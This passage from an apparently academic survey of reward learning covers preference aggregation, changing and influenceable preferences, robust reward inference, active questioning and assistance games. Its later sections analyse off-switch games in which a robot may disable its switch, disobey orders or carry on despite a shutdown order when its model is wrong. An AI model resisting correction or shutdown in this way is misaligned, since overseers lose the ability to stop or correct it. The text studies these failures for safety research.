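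They choose the average partly because comparisons reveal each group's rewards only up to an added constant. A rule that helps the worst-off group would depend on these arbitrary constants, as worst-case planning did in inverse reward design. Under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that don't depend on them.

Averaging still requires a common scale. Suppose two groups feel equally strongly, but one has a beta of 1 and the other a beta of 0.1. A learner that assumes a beta of 1 for both will infer rewards ten times as large for the first group. That group will then dominate the average because it is more careful.

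### Rules with stated fairness properties

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, offers a way to avoid comparing how strongly people feel. Researchers decide which properties a voting rule should have, then look for rules that have them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of people prefer A, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives A. So does Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Kim and colleagues would rather the probability of each answer reflect the share of people who like it best.

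Comparisons put only an upper limit on each of these shares. If only 40% of people prefer Y to X, at most 40% can have Y as their favourite. The proposed rule therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other answer. For X, Y and Z in the earlier table, the lowest win rates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the rule picks X 55% of the time, Y 36% and Z 9%. The true shares of favourites are 60%, 30% and 10%.

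Kim and colleagues prove that their rule has four properties:

- Moving an answer up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favours it too.
- Every favourite gets at least some guaranteed fraction of its share.
- A group that misreports its preferences can't raise its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's size. For a group of 20%, the limit is 60%.

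Standard RLHF has only the first two properties, and NLHF has only the second. No rule can guarantee the third and also always choose an answer that beats every other by a majority. Kim and colleagues add a setting that controls the trade-off between these two aims.

The rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In its most proportional form, its picks beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The worst-served film got 49% of its proportional share on average, while RLHF gave some people's favourites no probability. When a group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but less than 0.1 under an intermediate setting of the new rule. The results for language models were less clear. When groups differed in the expertise they wanted, the worst-served group got 14% of its share under the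 new rule and 13% under DPO.

Adding near-duplicate answers can change the results of both the Borda count and the proportional rule. Suppose the chatbot in the opening example can also give B2, a copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse. The majority ranks the answers A, B, B2 and the minority ranks them B, B2, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and B2 every time, which averages 70%, so B now has the highest Borda count, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. Here the copy helps B, the more beneficial answer, but a copy of A could equally help A.

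The proportional rule still gives A 60% and B 40% in this case, because B2 never beats B. But if both groups are evenly divided over whether B or B2 is better, the lowest win rates are 0.6 for A and 0.4 each for B and B2, so B and B2 together get 57%. Counting near-copies as a single answer would help in that case. Averaging the groups' rewards avoids the problem because it scores each answer independently of the others.

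### One shared reward or several

A system can also keep a separate reward for each group or person. The table shows each approach applied to the opening example, without the copy of B.

| Approach | What the learner must know | Response | Average benefit | Can near-copies change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Comparisons | A for everyone | 0.6 | Yes |
| Proportional rule | Comparisons | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 1.96 | Yes |
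| Average of group rewards | Comparisons and each labeller's group | B for everyone | 4 | No |
| Separate group rewards | Comparisons and the group of each labeller and user | A for the majority, B for the minority | 4.6 | No |

Averaging the groups' rewards gives this result only if people's errors show how strongly each group feels. Learning a separate reward for each group requires only that group's favourite, so there is no need to compare one person's feelings with another's.

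A shared reward is necessary when the system can't tell which group a user belongs to. It also pools everyone's data, while separate rewards take more training and storage, and each is learned from fewer comparisons. Shirali and colleagues add that a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety can matter more than individual preferences. For example, a personal reward for someone who likes being agreed with might teach the system to confirm her false beliefs.

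The case against a shared reward is that it has to serve some people badly when people want different things. Even B, the best shared answer on average, is worth nothing to 60% of people. Someone also has to decide how much weight each group gets, which Shirali and colleagues regard as a social and policy question. For example, a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Shirali and colleagues also argue against treating a policy trained on an average as a statement of what the population wants.

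A system can combine a shared reward for accuracy and safety with personal rewards for matters such as length and tone. But even a personal reward pools judgements that someone made at different times, and their preferences may have changed in between.

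## Is there a stable goal to learn when preferences change?

Suppose the garden owner picks the path in May and the lawn in September. One answer may be a random slip. She may have been learning what she likes, if she expected to mind trampled grass until she saw how quickly it recovers. Or her wishes may have changed, perhaps because she was proud of the lawn in May and has since lost interest in it.

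A robot that uses the Boltzmann model with a beta of 1 can fit the two answers in all three ways. If g never changed, the best fit is g = 1, which makes the routes equally good and gives the pair of answers a probability of 0.25. If g fell from 2 to 0, the probability is 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.78, whether g stands for how much she expected to mind or how much she really minded.

More answers can rule out random error. If she picked the path 9 times out of 10 in May and the lawn 9 times out of 10 in September, her answers are about 1,600 times as probable if her chance of picking the lawn rose from 10% to 90% as they are if it stayed at 50%. But no number of route choices can show whether she learned what she wanted or her wishes changed, because both predict the same answers. The difference matters next May, because the robot should cross the lawn if she was learning, since she never minded the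 grass as much as she thought, but if her wishes changed, they may change back.

### Which goals can a reward function express?

In all three cases the robot assumes that a reward function can express what she wants at any one time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles whose outcomes are histories, or sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a reward function can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

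| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, she prefers one or likes them equally. Having no view at all, as some people have about justice and mercy, breaks the condition. |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. |
| Independence | If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. |
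| Continuity | If she ranks a banana between an apple and chocolate, some weighted coin toss for an apple or chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. |

The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem of 1947. They guarantee that each history can have a value, and that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. The fifth makes it possible to build up the value one step at a time:

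value of (step, then the rest) = r(step) + gamma(step) × value of the rest

Without the fifth condition a reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Preferences only rank things, so the fifth condition needs a way to compare differences without numbers. Bowling and colleagues do this with gambles. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D if she is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C.

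A goal with a strict limit can violate these conditions. Suppose the owner wants as few steps as possible, provided that the robot tramples no more than one cell of grass per trip on average. The lawn takes 4 steps but crosses 2 cells, so she prefers the path, which takes 6 steps and crosses no grass. She would like it even better if the robot chose between the two routes by coin toss, which averages 5 steps and 1 cell. No reward function can express this goal, because the expected reward of the coin toss would be the average of the two routes' rewards, which can't be higher than both.

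This goal breaks independence, because she prefers the path to the lawn, but when each is mixed equally with the path, she prefers the mixture that includes the lawn. It also breaks continuity. She ranks the path between the coin toss and the lawn, but no mixture of those two is exactly as good as the path, because adding any lawn trips to the coin toss exceeds the limit.

The owner might also want the robot to alternate between routes so that it doesn't wear a track in the grass. The reward for a step would then have to depend on which route the robot took last time, which violates the fifth condition. This problem is easier to fix, because the designer can include that route in the state.

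People's choices often violate the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it, and that their theorem concerns only goals. This doesn't help a learner that has only the behaviour to learn from. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, argues that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and can be intransitive.

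Some of these violations may come from pooling answers over time. Suppose the owner prefers the path over the lawn in May, the lawn over the route along its edge in July, and that route over the path in September. Her preferences may have been consistent on each date, but the pooled answers form a cycle that no single reward function can produce.

### Answers that depend on the question

An answer can also depend on what came just before it. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports six experiments on this, including one in which social security numbers affected what people would pay. According to HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, 55 students in a marketing research class wrote down the last two digits of their number and said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products. The products were worth between 10 and 100 dollars and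 included wine, chocolates and computer equipment. The students then bid for them in an auction, and those with higher digits tended to bid more.

Although the digits influenced the overall level of bids, people still offered more for better or larger items. Ariely and colleagues warn that this consistency can create the illusion of stable underlying preferences. A learner that checks whether someone's answers fit together would therefore miss the digits' influence. The researchers also found that the effect did not decrease with experience, so it isn't just a stage in learning what one likes.

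The same mechanism could make the order of questions matter. In the garden, g is the number of extra steps the owner would accept to spare one cell of grass. Suppose the robot starts by asking whether she would accept 1 extra step, and she settles on a g of 1.5. If it had started with 8 steps, she might have settled on 5. In both cases she might then answer consistently, accepting twice as many steps to spare two cells. After the building work, a g of 1.5 favours the lawn and a g of 5 favours the path, so the route would depend on which question the robot asked first.

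She still has preferences despite the effect. Whichever question came first, she would rather the robot trampled one cell than two. Economists have run further experiments to examine how large the effect is in other settings, for example in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012).

### A teacher who is still learning

If the owner is only learning what she likes, there is still one goal to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several film genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. Earlier methods for learning from imperfect people mostly assume a fixed policy, so they treat her early experiments as being as good evidence of her taste as her later choices.

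The learner can't recover how much she values each option just from knowing that her mistakes fade. It can do better if she follows the Boltzmann model and her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the learner's error then has two parts. One is sampling error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, and the other comes from the average error in her own estimates so far. The guarantee is weaker when she rarely picks some options. They conjecture that guarantees for other measures of error don't have this weakness.

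Suppose the owner's g is 0.5, but for her first 100 trips she thinks it is 1.5. She picks the path 73% of the time during those trips and 27% afterwards. After 1,000 trips she has picked it about 32% of the time overall, which implies a g of 0.61. A learner that assumed a fixed policy would reach the same estimate, but with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.68, which excludes the true value. The new analysis allows for her early mistakes. After 10,000 trips they hardly matter, and the estimate is 0.51.

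All this requires her true goal g to stay the same while her estimates approach it. If she had actually minded the grass more during the first 100 trips than she did later, the calculation would average her old goal with her new one.

### When the system changes what people want

A system that interacts with someone for a long time may change her preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this by adding the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change both the cognitive state and the state of the environment. In this model, a policy influences her if her reward functions develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing.

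If one policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have, that policy is the obvious choice. Otherwise someone has to decide which reward functions count. Adding her cognitive state to the state, as the designer did with the robot's previous route, allows the reward to depend on what she currently wants, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would value the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each exposure at 100. If we count doing nothing as 0, three exposures total 100 if we judge each one by Bob's preferences when it happens, −300 if we judge all three by his original preferences, and 300 if we judge them by his final preferences.

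Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her judgement at the end, applied to every step | Ignores any objections she had before the system influenced her |
| Initial reward | Her judgement at the start, applied to every step | Can lock in her early preferences or make her unhappy later |
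| Natural shifts | What she would have thought at each step without the system | Prevents the system from helping her improve on those preferences, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour influence, and limits what the system can do |
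| Privileged reward | One reward function, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can change her so that she no longer shares it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All her possible reward functions, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

A system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences gains nothing from changing them, but it may keep acting on them after the person's preferences have changed. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. The system will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though once he is a poet he values each further step at −10. Collecting new preferences from time to time may not help either. If Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

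According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because a labeller judges an answer after reading it, and by then the answer may already have flattered or persuaded her.

Shortening a system's planning horizon can prevent it from influencing people in ways that take many steps or produce reward slowly, but it can also hide delayed harms. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead learns that clickbait attracts clicks but not that it later erodes users' trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

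The examples are deliberately small, and the researchers know every reward function in them and how it changes. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the dispute remains even with complete information. The numbers also don't determine whether an influence is good. Suppose a child dislikes her first piano lesson as much as Bob dislikes his first conspiracy theory, and the lesson makes her love music as much as he comes to love conspiracies. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but many people would approve of the lesson and object to what happened to Bob.

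### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues describe a user with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

One answer is to follow her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is a well-known version for humanity as a whole. If the user has forgotten her doctor's warning, this approach favours her earlier instruction. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that some changes of mind involve no new information. If she has come to care more about enjoying her food and less about living longer, neither preference is better informed than the other. They also doubt that anyone knows how to turn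 such ideals into a working procedure. A defender can reply that many mistakes, such as forgetting the warning, are easy to identify, and that a system can correct those without settling the harder cases. The reply is sound, but it doesn't cover a user whose values have changed.

The assistant could instead follow her present preferences, updating its estimate of them as it goes, and order the food. This respects her authority over her own life and requires no theory of an ideal self. The main objection is that the assistant may have caused the change. If its training rewarded her satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Designers could forbid the system to influence preferences, but then a tutor or a therapy chatbot couldn't do its job. They could also let her say which changes in herself she would welcome.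 Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to include such preferences, but the system could influence these too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should aim to meet the norms that suit its role, rather than to satisfy preferences, and that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain of what someone wants, leaves hard choices to her, and respects the values behind her requests. It lets those values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. Her preferences are still evidence about how to help. In the fast food example, such an assistant might remind her why she gave the earlier instruction and then let her decide.

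In their view, much current training already works this way, because labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would want it themselves. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But researchers seldom describe their aims this way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

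It is unclear who should decide the norms. People disagree about them, and norms can change or be oppressive, just as preferences can. An assistant that must let values develop without manipulating them also needs to know which influences are acceptable, the same question that distinguishes Bob's case from the piano pupil's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the people affected should negotiate the norms, and that different systems can follow different ones. People may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave than on what would be best for each user. Carroll and colleagues add that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That is reassuring for an assistant that gives a reminder and lets the user decide, but less so for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because deciding how someone should change is a large part of the work.

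## How should a system act while the goal is still uncertain?

The robot can't put off its deliveries until it knows how much the owner minds trampled grass. After she chose the path once, the robot's weights on g values of 0.5, 2 and 3 were 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46. The building work has now lengthened the path to 9 steps. To pick a route, the robot could act on the average of its candidate rewards, guard against the worst of them, or ask her first. The table shows each route's value and largest possible regret.

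| Route | g = 0.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | Weighted average | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | −5 | −8 | −10 | −8.5 | −10 | 1 |
| 9-step path | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average return crosses the lawn, as does one that minimises the largest regret. A robot that maximises the worst return takes the path.

### Acting on the average reward

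The expected return of a plan is a sum over steps, in which each step's reward counts in proportion to its discounted probability. Averaging this sum over the candidate reward functions gives the same result as averaging the rewards first and then planning with that single average:

average of (−4 − 2g) = −4 − 2 × (average of g)

The spread of the candidates therefore doesn't affect the robot's choice. A robot that is certain g is 2.27, the average here, crosses the lawn. So does a robot that assigns equal probability to g being 0 or 4.54, although it has an even chance of leaving the owner worse off by about 4 steps.

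In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that planning with several candidate rewards is equivalent to planning with their average only if the robot can't learn more about the reward. If it can, it has a reason to find out which candidate is right, but it loses that reason if it replaces the candidates with their average.

### Guarding against the worst compatible reward

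The robot in Lavaland planned for the worst return, so its choices could depend on arbitrary constants in the sampled reward functions. Using regret avoids this problem, because a constant added to every route's value cancels when we subtract one value from another.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build a general method on losses of this kind. They turn each piece of feedback into the set of reward functions that it allows, and keep only the functions that belong to every set. They then describe the intended use by listing the learner's options and giving each option a loss under each reward function. If the use is planning, the loss is regret. The robust choice is

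the option x that minimises (largest loss of x over all compatible reward functions)

The loss that remains after this choice measures how uninformative the feedback is for that use. It also gives an upper bound on the harm from the remaining ambiguity, whereas the framework of Skalse and colleagues could establish only whether that ambiguity was harmless.

Lazzati and Metelli's learner keeps a set of compatible rewards without weighting them. If the owner never errs, her choice of the path rules out a g of 0.5 and leaves 2 and 3. On the new trip, each route then has a largest regret of 1, because the lawn has a regret of 1 if g is 3 and the path has a regret of 1 if g is 2. Tossing a coin between the routes reduces the largest expected regret to 0.5, the lowest possible. Most existing methods would pick one of the two values arbitrarily and risk a regret of 1.

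How hard it is to find the robust choice depends on the feedback and the use. Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much more one policy is worth to a person than another. It accepts demonstrations that fall short of the best by at most a known amount, and comparisons of trajectories or policies. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It estimates from sample trajectories how often each policy takes each action in each state. For demonstrations, it also explores the environment to estimate the outcome probabilities.
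2. It searches the compatible reward functions for the largest difference in value between the two policies, M, and the smallest, m. Both searches are convex problems, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.
3. It reports the midpoint, (M + m) / 2, and the largest possible error, (M − m) / 2.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the true error exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case error by at most epsilon, a tolerance the user chooses. The reported limit is also accurate to within epsilon. For S states, A actions and trips of H steps, the number of sample trajectories needed from each policy is at most proportional to

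S × A × H⁵ / (epsilon² × xi²)

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires a reward function that satisfies every piece of feedback with a margin of at least xi. Halving epsilon takes about four times as much data.

The demonstration of Rob-ReL uses a road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which a simulated person called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. One policy always steers right and the other always steers left, and the true difference in their value to her is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL calculated that the difference was between −0.62 and 1.02. It therefore reported the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary compatible reward function could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. This error bound also assumes that every piece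 of feedback is correct.

### Information and the value of an answer

The third response is to ask. A common rule for choosing a question is to maximise the expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about g now − average uncertainty about g after the answer

Uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and the robot's three weights have 1.42 bits. Equivalently, the information gain from a question is the uncertainty in the owner's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew g, which comes only from her carelessness. If the robot asks her to compare the 6-step path with the lawn again, her answer has 0.61 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.38 would remain, so the information gain is 0.23 bits. Active inverse reward design selects questions in the same way.

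The robot could also ask her to compare the 9-step path with the lawn, which gives 0.24 bits of information. By this measure the two questions are almost equally good, but they differ in how much they improve the robot's decisions.

| Question | Information gain | Value if the path takes 6 steps | Value if the path takes 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-step path or lawn? | 0.23 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 9-step path or lawn? | 0.24 bits | 0 | 0.22 steps |

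A question has value for a decision only if its answer could change what the robot does. On the original trip, the robot takes the path as long as its average g is above 1. If she unexpectedly chose the lawn, the average would fall to 1.13 after the 6-step question and to 1.89 after the 9-step question. No single answer to either question would change the robot's choice, so neither has any value for that decision.

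On the new trip, the robot crosses the lawn unless its average g is above 2.5. If she chose the 6-step path again, the average would rise only to 2.47. But if she chose the 9-step path, it would rise to 2.74, and the robot would switch. The probability of this answer is 0.45, and switching would then save 0.48 steps on average, so asking would save 0.22 steps on average. If answering is less trouble to her than walking that far, the robot should ask.

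Judging questions one at a time can undervalue a series. Two lawn answers in a row to the 6-step question would lower the average g to 0.62 and send the robot across the lawn even on the original trip. This has a probability of about 0.07, so the pair is worth about 0.06 steps, although the first question is worth nothing alone. Information gain is a reasonable substitute when the robot doesn't know which decisions it will face. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so the robot may also have to ask about a different garden.

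### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A teacher showing a robot arm how to carry a mug may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. A standard learner takes this inattention as evidence that distance from the person doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to prevent this by changing both the learner's starting beliefs and what the learner tells the teacher.

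The method starts from an earlier technique that sorts a task's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected, and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it inferred about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair by information gain. Because nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, it selects trajectories that differ in them. The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that.

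Merker and colleagues first tested this on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying coffee near a laptop. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, the method scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination.

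Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the results improved over the first few questions and then got worse. If a person compares two trajectories only by their distance from her, her answers can't show how she would weigh that distance against the laptop's safety.

The researchers then ran a study with 12 people, who each answered ten questions on each of two tasks in four conditions. The conditions covered every combination of using or not using the new starting beliefs and explanations. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference when ranking the four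 conditions. Some said they would rather balance all the features themselves.

The participants pursued an assigned goal, and the robot received the correct list of neglected features. The study is therefore good evidence that targeted questions help once the robot has that list, but it doesn't test whether the robot can identify the neglected features itself. In the simulations the robot had to predict the list, and it started at a disadvantage when it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected.

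### Sharing a reward that only one player knows

So far, a designer has had to decide when the robot should ask and when it should act. *Assistance games* make asking and acting part of one problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which gave the framework its other name, defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, such as g, that only the person observes. Both players know the prior over this parameter and see each other's actions.

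Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, with no separate reward for teaching or learning. The robot asks the 9-step question if the expected saving outweighs the owner's trouble in answering. Otherwise, it continues with the delivery.

Teaching can reveal more than ordinary good behaviour. Imagine that the garden has a second 6-step route, which crosses some grass. An owner who minds the grass always takes the path, while one who doesn't mind has two equally good routes and takes each half the time. If the robot considers both kinds of owner equally likely and sees her take the path, the probability that she minds is

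1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this kind of ceiling arises whenever all the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. The learner can't become certain of the first goal from one observation, even if the person never errs. But an owner who knows that the robot is watching could cross the grass to show that she doesn't mind. If the robot expects this, it can infer from her taking the path that she does mind.

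Finding such strategies takes a lot of computation. The standard solution treats the two players as one planner that must choose an action for the person under every possible goal. With 4 actions and 20 goals, there are about a trillion combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the simulated person acted in ways that taught the robot her goal, and the robot earned more reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

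### Why an uncertain robot might accept correction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. Acting at once means bypassing the person's control, for example by disabling the switch. If the robot waits, the person either allows the plan or presses the switch.

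If the plan is worth U to the person and being switched off is worth 0, a person who never errs allows the plan only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be lower than the value of acting at once or of switching off. It is strictly higher if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Like the answer to a question, a stop press is valuable because it can improve what the robot does.

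In the garden, the robot could announce that it plans to cross the lawn, wait, and take the 9-step path instead if the owner objects. Compared with that path, crossing is worth 4, 1 or −1, depending on g. The table shows how the value of waiting varies with the owner's reliability.

| Owner | Cross without waiting | Announce the plan and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Beta of 1 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
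| Beta of 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

With a beta of 1, waiting gains about 0.22 steps, exactly as much as the 9-step question, because she faces the same choice. With a beta of 0.1, she errs so often that the robot expects to serve her better by ignoring her. A robot that is already sure that g is 2 also expects to do better by ignoring her, even if her beta is 1, because it values crossing at 1 and waiting at only 0.73.

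For a belief shaped like a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two influences:

gain from waiting = variance of U × sensitivity − |average U| × probability that she overrules the robot

Sensitivity is the average increase in the probability that the person allows the plan when U rises by one unit. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when the person has good judgement. An example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car knows what to do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

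Designers could make a robot accept correction more readily by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations, the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose between. The model also assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and decide for itself.

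The formula also relies on the bell curve, and the results for careless owners rely on Boltzmann errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both assumptions as typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of errors. That choice depends on only five statistics.

### What if the robot's model is wrong?

The robot's incentive to wait comes from its beliefs about the person and her goals. If those beliefs are wrong, the incentive may disappear just when she needs the robot to wait.

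*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that may disobey orders. If the robot's model is correct, the best policy is to act on the mean of its posterior estimate of what the person wants. On average, this does at least as well as always obeying. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person. It therefore obeys less as it grows more confident, which helps the person only if that confidence is justified.

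A robot whose model lacks something its owner cares about may be confident without good reason. If the owner likes shade, she might order the robot to take an 8-step route under the trees. That route crosses no grass but is longer than the original path, so no value of g makes it the better choice, and the robot will never follow the order. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still learned to do well.

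*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a starker example, in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52 × theta. Theta is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52 × theta. This robot is still uncertain about theta, but it values the risky action at 2 or 54, which is better than the safe action either way. A shutdown order may give it information about theta but can't change its decision, so it carries on. When theta is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 she could gain at best.

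The theorems about accepting correction don't apply to this robot, because they assume its posterior is correct. Carey's probabilities and losses are invented, so they don't show how often such faults occur. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has already failed, and the posterior is least likely to be correct in those cases.

Milli and colleagues propose several safeguards. Designers can include too many features rather than too few. The robot can act on the reward that best fits the person's orders instead of the posterior average, because in their setting the best fit leads to the same actions even if the robot misjudges how reliable the person is. The robot can also spend an initial period obeying every order while it checks its model. After each order, it fits a reward to that order alone and tests whether that reward would make it obey. If its model is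 correct, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot assumes it is missing features and keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Carey replies that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others. He also considers building in a rule that always obeys the shutdown order. In his example, this restores a positive expected value of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the place where the order works, as a faulty robot otherwise would. Giving the robot a bonus for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. Too large a bonus makes it switch itself off even when it works properly, and a bonus that exactly replaces its expected reward fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit.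 Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small part that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward model being right.

### An assistance game with 10^400 goals

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player sees the plan of a house and builds it from blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but has to infer the plan from what the player does. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct action and −1 for each incorrect one.

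The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It trains a network to predict the block at each position and the player's next action, then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions before choosing one.

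Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant also needed a model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models. Models that only maximised reward predicted human actions badly and built too fast, while those that only imitated people built too slowly. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. The table shows how assistants did with a simulated player of this kind on houses they hadn't seen in training.

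| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the player | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained with the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed the others.

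These results show that the computation is feasible with a huge number of goals. They are weaker evidence about how the system performs when its models are wrong, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and the players followed a given plan. The researchers also did not compare the system with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single building moves.

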